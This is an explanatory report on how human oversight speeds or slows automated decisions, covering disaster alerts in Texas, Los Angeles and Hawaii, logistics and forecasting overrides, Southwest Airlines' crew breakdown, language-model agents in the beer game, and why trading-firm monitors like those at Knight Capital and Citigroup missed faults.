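In the United States, a person decides whether to send most public warnings, although earthquake alerts go out automatically. A warning may be late because that person took time to judge whether to send it, or because nobody was on duty, it was unclear who should decide, or the software was slow or confusing. Only the first of these delays comes from human oversight itself, and an agency can fix the others while still having a person approve warnings.

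### From a forecast to a phone

A meteorologist at the National Weather Service can send a warning to phones in a flood's path without asking another agency. The service's 122 forecast offices monitor radar and rain and river gauges around the clock. They send warnings through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which passes them to mobile networks, broadcasters and weather radio. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs IPAWS but does not review or approve the service's messages, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service’s Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026).

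Rules that people set beforehand determine which channels carry a warning. The lowest grade of flash flood warning does not trigger phone alerts, so the office for Austin and San Antonio gives all its flash flood warnings a higher grade. River flood warnings, a separate product, never trigger phone alerts.

Counties and cities can also use IPAWS, for example to tell a few streets to evacuate. An official first has to take an online FEMA course and apply for permission, and the county has to buy software from a private supplier, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. In an emergency, the official writes the message from scratch, enters the right codes and gets any approval local policy requires. No federal policy specifies when or whether to send an alert. Many counties also have a local system such as CodeRED, which mainly reaches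 people who have signed up for it.

These are rule-based tools for delivering messages that people write. None of the failures described below was a decision by AI.

### Texas: one minute to approve, hours to ask

Early on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, and 119 people there died or went missing. The times below come from the inspector general's review and the sheriff's testimony to lawmakers. KPRC's *Kerr County Sheriff details response timeline for deadly July 4 floods* (2025) reports the testimony.

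| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | The Weather Service sends a flash flood warning to phones |
| About 3:00 | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:38–3:43 | Forecasters call the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office five times without getting through |
| 4:03 | Forecasters declare a flash flood emergency, their gravest alert |
| 4:22 | A volunteer fire department asks for a CodeRED alert |
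| 4:23 | A sheriff's sergeant approves it |
| 5:01 | The alert goes out |
| 5:10 | The gauge at Hunt gives its last reading, 37.5 feet |

The forecasters' own decision caused little delay. Their first warning came an estimated 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage at Hunt. Later they tried to reach someone in the county who could confirm what the radar showed. When nobody answered, they declared the emergency anyway, at most 25 minutes after their first call. The earlier warning was in force throughout.

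Downstream in Kerrville, a rule made in advance did more harm. Forecasters issued a river flood warning for the town at 3:33, but the rule kept it from triggering phone alerts. The first phone alert for that stretch of river came at 5:34, 26 minutes before flood stage. If the earlier warning had reached phones, people in Kerrville would have had almost two and a half hours' notice before flood stage, although that warning predicted only moderate flooding.

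The county took much longer to act. The county judge, its top elected official, was away at a lake house, the emergency coordinator was ill in bed, and the sheriff slept until 4:20. The emergency plan listed warning the public and evacuating low-lying areas as possible responses to a flash flood warning. It also named successors for absent officials, and the coordinator's was the fire marshal. But the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that the coordinator had no delegate on watch.

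More than three hours passed between the first warning and the request for a county alert. The two dispatchers could easily have sent an alert for most of that time. Between 1:14 and 3:30, they handled seven calls and 22 radio transmissions, about one every five minutes. Between the request and 5:01, they handled 19 calls and 168 transmissions, about one every 13 seconds. The approval took one minute, but no one sent the alert for another 38 minutes.

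Sources disagree on the exact delay. Texas Public Radio's *Texts among officials show confusion about missing campers during July 4 floods* (2026) describes records that put the alert at 4:40 and show that it reached 1,113 users. Good Morning America reported that the first CodeRED message came about 90 minutes after the request, and that some messages did not arrive until after 10 a.m. Slow delivery may explain part of the disagreement. Approval was the quickest step in any of these accounts.

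Once awake, the coordinator sent no IPAWS alert because the Weather Service had already issued more than a dozen alerts and he thought that was enough. That judgement looks poor, because none of the five phone messages that the inspector general's review reproduces told people to move to higher ground. That instruction appeared only in the longer text for other channels, which ProPublica quotes as if phones had received it. The county's CodeRED message told people in the Hunt area to evacuate or get to high ground, but it reached few of them.

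Dick Eastland, who ran Camp Mystic with others, was awake watching the weather but still misjudged the danger to the summer camp, where 28 people died. After the 1:14 warning he moved boats and equipment but saw no threat to the cabins, and he began evacuating them only at about 3:00. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees concluded that all the campers could have walked to safety until then. The camp's written plan told campers to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions.

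Since then Texas has required sirens in the parts of the flooded area that had flooded before, and stricter emergency plans for camps. KSAT's *A year after deadly floods, Texas lawmakers haven’t addressed training* (2026) reported in July that the state still required no training for local emergency coordinators.

### Los Angeles: a late order and a misdirected one

The Eaton fire started on the evening of 7 January 2025 and spread into Altadena, a community in Los Angeles County. Just before midnight, firefighters suggested evacuating the area from Altadena west to La Cañada Flintridge, PBS SoCal reports. The first evacuation order for west Altadena went out about three and a half hours later, at 3:25 a.m. All 17 deaths that officials had confirmed by 21 January were in parts of west Altadena that received late orders, according to FireRescue1's *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response*.

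The published accounts don't show how much of that time anyone spent deciding. The county sent no evacuation alerts between 1 and 3 a.m. According to an official report quoted by ArcaMax, fire officials believed every area at risk had already received a warning or an order. Officials who believed this had no reason to deliberate about west Altadena. But dispatchers had received at least 14 reports of fire there before the order went out. The official report casts doubt on whether the early calls matched the places that burned, but even an uncertain call could have prompted someone to check which areas the alerts had covered.

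Strong winds had grounded the aircraft that might have shown officials where the fire was. According to the Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025), the county's outside review, McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), attributed the delays to a lack of resources and outdated alert policies. The review also found that the emergency operations centre was largely ineffective. These findings suggest that poor information and coordination caused most of the delay, but they aren't enough to estimate it in minutes.

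A later investigation found that officials had not intentionally delayed evacuation decisions for the area, but this does not explain why the order took so long. Residents who had pushed for a civil rights inquiry by the state's attorney general called the investigation "deflection without accountability", according to *Report finds no failures in Altadena fire evacuations* (2026).

The same month, the county made the opposite mistake when officials sent an evacuation message meant for one area to all ten million residents. ProPublica cites a congressional report that found the location data had failed to save properly in IPAWS, probably because of a fault in the supplier's software. Approval offered little protection, because the officials had approved a message for the right area. To catch the error, someone would have had to check which area IPAWS had received before the message went out.

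### Hawaii: 38 minutes to take back a mistake

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones and broadcasters across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The state's emergency agency was running a drill. The officer who sent the alert had failed to hear or understand this and thought the threat was real, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone networks (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*).

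The recording that opened the drill contained both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". Other officers on duty understood that it was an exercise, according to the FCC's preliminary report, reproduced in All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018). But one officer could send an alert without anyone else's agreement. The software asked for confirmation, which can stop someone who has pressed the wrong button, but this officer meant to send the alert and clicked yes.

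Officials spent almost none of the 38 minutes before the phone correction working out what had happened. The US Pacific Command, which is responsible for telling the state about real missile threats, quickly verified that there was none, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. The state emergency agency cancelled the alert at 8:12, which only stopped it from reaching more devices. People who had already received it heard nothing until 8:20, when the agency posted a correction on social media. The correction to phones and broadcasters followed at 8:45. Staff had not prepared one in advance, so they had to choose a type of alert, write the text and enter it into the software.

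The FCC blamed the false alert on human error combined with inadequate safeguards. Hawaii has since required two officers to validate every alert and every test, and has prepared a correction message in advance. The other officers on duty had recognised the exercise, so a check by a second officer would probably have stopped the false alert. If a real missile left people 12 minutes to find shelter and the check took 30 seconds, it would use about 4% of that time.

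### When people decide against a warning

Deliberation sometimes delays urgent warnings. As wildfires approached Gatlinburg, Tennessee, in 2016, state and local officials spent 15 minutes consulting one another about an evacuation alert, according to ProPublica. Mobile service and electricity then failed, and many people in the fire's path never received the message. More than a dozen people died, though nobody knows how many of them an earlier alert would have saved.

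Counting minutes of delay also understates the harm from human control, because it leaves out the warnings that officials decide not to send. During the 2017 wildfires in Sonoma County, California, officials sent no IPAWS alerts to phones, partly because they feared that people outside the danger zone would receive them and block the roads. In Yancey County, North Carolina, the emergency manager had once sent an alert that also reached neighbouring areas, and an angry colleague called him about it. When Hurricane Helene approached in 2024, he sent no alerts, and 11 people died in the county. He later said he wished he had tried harder.

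ProPublica found at least 15 major disasters since 2016 in which officials in the worst-hit places sent no IPAWS alert or sent it too late. In nine of the 11 cases with a completed review, the reviewers named poor training or planning as a key problem. ProPublica looked for failures, so its list can't show how often officials get these decisions right. Sonoma County's experience suggests that practice helps. The county expanded its emergency staff from five to 20, wrote message templates in advance and sent 59 alerts in the 2020 fire season. Nobody died in its two major fires that year, although those fires moved more slowly through crowded areas than the worst fires of 2017.

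AI would have helped in these emergencies only if it had shortened the steps that took the time. A better flood model would have made little difference to Kerr County's alert, because officials did not act on the forecast they already had. A rule that automatically sent the county's message whenever forecasters declared a flash flood emergency would have sent it at 4:03, almost an hour before the time the sheriff gave for the actual alert. That rule needs no AI, though officials would have to approve it beforehand. An AI model that drafts messages could have helped in Hawaii, but so could a prepared text. An AI agent in the officer's place during the drill might have misunderstood the same contradictory recording and sent the alert just as quickly.

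### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Officials often hold back warnings because they fear that people will stop listening. In the Texas flood, fatigue from repeated flash flood warnings is an unlikely explanation for what happened at Camp Mystic, because those warnings had become rare there. The Texas committees' report counts two that applied to the camp in the summer months between October 2007 and July 2025, compared with 34 in the five or so years before. Much of the drop is probably due to a change in October 2007, when the Weather Service stopped warning whole counties and began to draw smaller areas around each storm. The Texas Tribune (2025) raised alert fatigue as a possible factor in the flood because people in the area often receive flood watches, but a watch only means that flooding is possible.

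The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes in areas with different false alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries from otherwise similar tornadoes. They did not observe how people responded to the warnings, so other differences between the areas may account for part of the effect.

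Other studies find that false alarms have little effect on how people respond to later warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in 1996. The first had led to evacuations that proved unnecessary for many people, but their paper *Crying Wolf* (1998) reports that this did little to change decisions about the second. In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided whether to salt roads against ice. Slightly fewer false alarms did not make them significantly more likely to follow the advice they were given, but telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions.

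These results are compatible. One unnecessary evacuation can leave people's trust intact, especially if they can see that the storm came close, while years of warnings without tornadoes may reduce it. People can also switch off the weather alerts on their phones, as residents of Yancey County told their emergency manager they had done, and they then miss all later alerts of that kind, even accurate ones. An official who withholds one justified warning to protect public trust therefore probably loses more than they gain, but this reasoning doesn't extend to a system that sends doubtful warnings every week.

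### The warnings that nobody sent

The best-known case of a person stopping a false warning is military. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and that ground radar had shown none. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov had only minutes, but he could check the report against a second source and what he knew about how a war would start. His superiors might have rejected the alarm anyway, so the case does not prove that he alone prevented a war.

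Similar decisions about public warnings are much harder to find. Forecasters regularly decide that a threatening radar signal needs no warning. When they are right, nothing happens and nobody investigates, whereas a late or false alert leads to hearings, timelines and several reports. The Weather Service issues more than 4,000 flash flood warnings a year and can check whether flooding followed each one, but those checks do not count the false alarms its staff prevented.

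An agency could count the false alarms that human approval prevents and the warnings it wrongly blocks by recording every alert that software or staff proposed, who held it back and why, and whether the event then occurred. Suppose an office held back 100 proposed flood alerts in a year, and floods followed in five of those cases. Its staff would have prevented 95 false alarms but failed to warn of five floods. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how many people each of those floods endangered and whether they received a warning some other way.

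## What happens when logistics decisions are automated and people may override them?

Unlike warning agencies, companies that automate their logistics often record what the software proposed, what a planner changed, and how much customers then bought, so researchers can count the good overrides as well as the bad ones. Logistics decisions, such as how many cases of soup to send to one shop, are also small and frequent, and a single mistake rarely does lasting damage.

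### From a weekly plan to a list of exceptions

A typical stock-control program forecasts how much of a product a shop will sell. It orders more once the stock in the shop and on its way falls below

reorder point = expected sales during delivery + safety stock.

Suppose a shop sells 20 cases of soup a day, delivery takes three days, and the manager wants 15 cases in reserve. The shop should then reorder when stock falls to 75 cases, its reorder point. If a busy morning raises the forecast to 30 cases a day, the reorder point rises to 105, and a shop with 90 cases, which was enough at opening, has to order by midday. Other programs assign loads to vehicles and choose their routes. Planners used to make such decisions daily or weekly, but software can repeat the calculations every few minutes, which planners call continuous replanning. The reorder calculation follows a fixed rule, but its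 forecast may come from a machine-learned model.

Faster planning does not shorten the time people have to correct an order. If a program orders soup at noon and the supplier accepts changes until 6 p.m., a planner has six hours to correct the order. Even after that, the shop can usually sell the extra soup later or send it to another branch. In contrast, a trading firm that acts ten microseconds too late cannot recover the missed trade, and an earthquake alert that arrives after the shaking cannot help the person who receives it. Some logistics decisions also leave little time for correction. A dispatcher may have only minutes to reroute a lorry before it passes the last exit, and a shop that orders too much fresh fish must sell it within days.

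Planners have time to review any one automated decision, but not all of them. For example, a program that recalculates its decision for each of 40,000 products every 15 minutes makes 3.84 million decisions a day. If it flags one in 10,000 as unusual, planners get 384 cases a day, which take 32 hours to review at five minutes each. That would fill the eight-hour shifts of four planners and leave no spare time for days with more or harder cases. Because planners would then review only the flagged decisions, whoever sets the threshold for a flag also decides which mistakes they might catch.

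### Which changes to a forecast help?

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Three were manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products) that forecast monthly, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), reports that people adjusted about 19% of the forecasts, or roughly 12,500. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of theirs, while the retailer changed 8% in one group of products and 14% in another.

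The software mostly used exponential smoothing, a fixed formula that moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest sales. The Q-learning investors in the ECB experiment corrected their estimates in the same way. If a product sells 100 units a week and a promotion will double sales next week, the formula still predicts 100. If it moves a fifth of the way towards the latest sales, it predicts 120 for the week after, when the promotion is over. A planner who has heard about the promotion can forecast both weeks more accurately.

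The 2006 version compares the software's error with the error after the planners' change, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Planners' change | Mean error, before → after | Median error, before → after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29% → 40% | 20% → 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 47% → 27% | 21% → 16% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 32% → 65% | 21% → 43% | 51% |
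| Retailer, lowered | 41% → 29% | 25% → 21% | 21% |

Lowering a forecast improved accuracy at both kinds of company. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly but the mean error rose, because some of the increases were far too large. The retailer's planners did about as well as chance at predicting whether sales would be above or below the software's forecast.

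Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by any amount. But the last column of the table avoids this problem, and it also shows that the retailer's planners did much worse with increases. Fildes and colleagues attribute the pattern to optimism. Planners might also have raised forecasts on purpose to avoid empty shelves, although they told the researchers that they aimed for accuracy.

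Larger changes tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast by less than their median increase, they got the direction right 36% of the time, compared with 61% for larger increases. A planner who makes a large change has probably heard about something specific, such as a promotion or a lost customer, whereas one who makes a small change may be reacting to random variation in past sales. Companies could save time and improve accuracy by discouraging small changes.

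Distrust of the software was reasonable, at least at the retailer, because repeating the last known sales figure gave a lower mean error than the forecasts of either the software or the planners.

Short deadlines probably did not cause the bad adjustments. Staff from sales, marketing, production and logistics agreed on the forecasts in weekly or monthly meetings, where they could discuss promotions, weather and stock. They may still have rushed individual products, since a three-hour meeting that covers 100 products leaves less than two minutes for each. The data do not include the time spent on each forecast, so researchers would need an experiment that varies the time available to separate the effects of haste and optimism.

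### The car parts that merchants refused to drop

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at a US retailer of car parts. The company's tool forecast demand for each part in each store from local car registrations, weather and past sales. It flagged products that sold poorly so that merchants, the head-office buyers who choose what the stores stock, could remove them from the shelves, but it did not place orders. The merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), which calls the tool AI.

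The retailer randomly assigned stores to two groups for a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products. It followed the merchants' overrides in one group and ignored them in the other. The trial is better evidence about profit than the forecasting study because the two groups should have differed only in whether overrides were followed.

Stores that followed people's overrides of the automated tool were 5.77% less profitable. But for parts new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. The overall effect was negative because most of the parts were older, and the tool did better on those.

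A new part has little sales history on which to base a forecast. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets it repaired through a dealer, who buys parts from the manufacturer. Manufacturers therefore see early which parts fail, and merchants learned this from talking to them. The researchers suggest that merchants could choose which products to carry, while the tool decides which stores should stock them. Merchants could then use what they hear from suppliers without having to judge thousands of older parts.

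Merchants had little reason to hurry these decisions. The retailer turned over its stock about once a year, so a merchant who took a week to consider a part used only about 2% of the time it would typically spend on the shelf. The trial did not measure how long merchants took, and its results don't show that rushing led them to choose badly. Extra time can help a merchant, who can use it to phone a supplier. In the London trading races, by contrast, a firm that waited would have learned nothing worth losing the trade for.

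People also override the timing of orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, reports that store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and hurried to order when it recommended none. Postponing an order gives a manager more time to think but can leave the shelf empty.

### How Southwest Airlines lost track of its crews

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2023-12-11* (2023) states that Southwest Airlines cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, affecting over two million passengers. The department's announcement, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), describes all these flights as cancelled. The department penalized Southwest for poor customer service, late notices and late refunds. It closed its investigation into unrealistic scheduling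 without a finding, and Southwest denied breaking the law. The explanation of what went wrong with the crews therefore comes mainly from the airline and its pilots' union, which each had reasons to blame something other than themselves.

*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023), the US Senate testimony of Southwest's chief operating officer, describes how disruption from a winter storm spread. The storm forced the airline to cancel almost all its flights in Denver and then at Chicago Midway. A quarter of its flight crews started and ended their assignments, which generally lasted three days, at those two airports. When a crew could not start on Thursday, its Friday and Saturday flights also had no crew, even in cities with clear skies.

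Southwest normally cancels flights in batches well before a storm. This time the weather was worse than forecast, and the airline kept cancelling flights shortly before departure. Its crew software, SkySolver, was an optimiser, a program that searches for the best set of assignments within given constraints. It needed each crew's current location and next assignment. Schedulers could not enter the changes quickly enough, so the program kept running but could not reassign the crews. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* adds that SkySolver was good at planning future changes but could not catch up once it fell behind.

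Suppose 300 crew changes arrive each hour and schedulers can enter only 200 into the software. After ten hours, 1,000 changes are waiting, and any new change will wait five hours. A flight due to leave in four hours will have departed or been cancelled before the software has the right crew list. A faster optimiser would not help, because it would still be using the outdated list. If the airline cancels enough flights in advance to cut new changes to 100 an hour, the schedulers can clear the backlog in ten hours.

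Staff tried to fill the gaps by telephone. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, testified that schedulers had to track crews by hand and that pilots who called in spent hours on hold. The pilots knew where they were, but schedulers could not collect that information fast enough to rebuild the schedule. At times, passengers waited on hold for an average of more than two hours, and the U.S. Department of Transportation found that over a million of them did not get prompt notice of a cancellation, diversion or delay.

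On 26 December Southwest decided to cut its schedule by about two thirds for the next three days. It flew about 1,500 flights a day, down from a holiday peak of about 4,000, while it moved crews and aircraft into position, according to its own review (Southwest Airlines, 2023). It resumed a full schedule on 30 December. The cut gave schedulers time, but it cancelled flights that might otherwise have carried passengers. Murray also counted 517 empty flights during the disruption, many on routes where the airline had cancelled passenger flights.

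Watterson mainly blamed a lack of preparation for winter, while Murray blamed years of neglected scheduling technology and procedures. Both can be right, since the storm caused the first cancellations and slow scheduling prolonged the disruption. Murray says other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, which suggests that the problem came from how Southwest used the software and the number of late changes, not from the optimiser alone.

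Southwest has since installed an upgrade that helps schedulers work through a backlog, trained extra staff for emergencies and set clearer thresholds for raising the alarm. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) credited the airline with $11 million of the penalty for investing $112.4 million in its operations control. By then Southwest ranked third of ten airlines for both punctuality and completed flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department attributes the improvement to the investment, but nine months of mostly ordinary flying are weak evidence of how the airline would handle another such storm.

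### AI agents play the beer game

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents could run a supply chain without planners. They often use the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order or brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses a version in which each keg in stock costs $0.50 a week and each keg owed but not delivered costs $1.

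Players tend to turn small changes in demand into large swings in orders, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Suppose each player orders as much as its customer just ordered, adds any increase since last week to build up stock, and subtracts any decrease. If shoppers buy five kegs instead of four, the retailer orders six, the wholesaler eight and the distributor 12, and the factory brews 20. If shoppers buy five again the next week, the factory brews nothing. No player has done anything obviously foolish, and making the same decisions faster would not help. An overoptimistic forecast by a planner at the retailer can grow in the same way as orders pass up to the factory.

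Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language-model agents and compared them with more than 100 students. The best agents cut average costs by up to 80% relative to the student teams. These agents used Qwen-3 4B, a small model, with improved prompts, shared data and spending limits. The usual rules forbid players to communicate, so some of the saving may come from the shared data rather than better judgement. Earlier research found that sharing stock levels also reduces, but does not eliminate, the swings among human players.

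The choice of model mattered most. Without shared data, many older models had costs about ten times those of the students, and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%.

Even agents with low average costs could order erratically. When Long and colleagues repeated a game with identical customer demand, the agents sometimes ordered very different amounts. These differences grew from week to week and from the retailer towards the factory, an effect the researchers call "agent bullwhip". Sampling several answers from the model for each decision did not remove the problem, which suggests that random variation in single answers was not the only cause. Further training that rewarded low costs for the whole chain helped most. A fixed budget also helped, because it kept agents from placing enormous orders after they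 ran out of stock.

The ordinary bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely further up the supply chain, looks milder with agents. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that the effect persisted when identical agents played, but that orders varied much less than in games between people. This is compatible with the erratic results, because orders can be fairly steady within most games and still differ a great deal from one game to the next. A company that gets a good result from one trial of an agent therefore has little idea what the next run will cost.

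With weekly orders and two-week deliveries, a planner would have days to question an agent that ordered ten times the usual amount. A budget limit would stop the order immediately, but it would also block a justified one, such as a large order before a festival the planner had heard about. The agents in these games played without a human supervisor, so the results do not show whether planners would have corrected the erratic orders or added optimistic ones of their own.

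## Why do people who monitor automated systems fail to stop faults in time?

The AI agents in the beer game had no supervisor, but trading firms employ people to watch their software. In two well-documented accidents involving rule-based software, those people acted late even though warnings had reached their screens or inboxes before the first faulty trade.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the accident to Power Peg, an old function in the router. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete,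 and did not test the function afterwards.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and no second technician checked the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

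Once the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept trading after the customers' orders were complete. The router turned 212 small orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the open, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the positions also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from.

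Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and orders sent to those servers then activated Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

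### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of their value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader then checked only one figure on the screen, although other fields displayed the true value. A data feed was down, so the software had used a price of −1 per unit and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

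At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel the whole basket or, with one click, dismiss every warning that allowed it, and chose to dismiss them. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, adds that 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks, which are limits no trader can override. The only warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no total because of the missing data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last window that gave the total of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

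| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it before trading | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended others during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

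The algorithm would have spread the sales over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled them at 9:10, it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, partly from orders that the controls later suspended. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the same block in London would have stopped the entire order.

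Two teams in London could have noticed the error. The desk that normally monitored the bank's own orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually monitored clients' orders, did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, the covering desk's staff phoned colleagues and checked newswires to find out why. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

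The trader found the error at 9:07 while checking a colleague's booking. The risk screen showed a bet of $800 million on falling prices, and the figure was growing quickly. It should have shown a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices.

### Long watches and rare faults

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed submarines. In an experiment he published in 1948, volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in equal steps. About 12 times every half-hour it jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Most of the increase came within the first hour, so a break every two hours would do little to prevent it.

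People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up searching each new picture sooner.

Some of these misses may be accidental responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had pressed "nothing there" out of habit. Wolfe and colleagues then used X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search, and people missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

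When software becomes more reliable, faults become rarer, and reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them. The software can still be worth having, because fewer faults may get through overall. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 items and misses faults at the rates in Wolfe's experiment, where people missed 16% of tools when one picture in ten contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did. If 1,000 items are faulty, the reviewer misses 160. If better software cuts the number of faulty items to 100, the reviewer misses 30, which is 81% fewer. The reduction would have been 90% if the miss rate had stayed at 16%.

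### What people lose by only watching

Steady reliability also discourages checking. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do two other tasks while an automatic system monitored engine gauges. Volunteers whose system's reliability stayed constant caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about four fifths. People who had only the gauges to watch did far better, so the failures were detectable, but the volunteers were attending to their other tasks.

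Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over when an automated system fails. Volunteers made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, at five levels ranging from no automation to full automation. When the system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make the next decision than those who had been deciding for themselves. They also understood the situation less well, although they had seen much the same information. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels, which kept people involved in the decision.

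People vary greatly in how long they take to resume control from an automated system. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of a self-driving car when there was no emergency. A design that allows only the time an average driver needs would leave the slowest drivers with far too little.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such problems tend to get worse as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which leaves people with the rare and difficult ones. Those tasks take more skill than routine work, but people no longer do the routine work that would have given them practice. People are also supposed to check decisions that the computer makes faster, and from more information, than they can. Bainbridge concluded that they can only judge whether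 the results look acceptable. Mitchell and colleagues add that beginners who rely on AI agents may never acquire the skill.

Recent evidence from medicine supports the argument about practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

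Some skills last longer than others when automation does the work. When Casner and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a flight simulator, airline pilots still handled the controls well but often lost track of their position or of what to do next. An occasional drill in stopping a trading program might therefore keep staff quick at the procedure without maintaining their ability to work out what has gone wrong.

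### Alarms that people learn to dismiss

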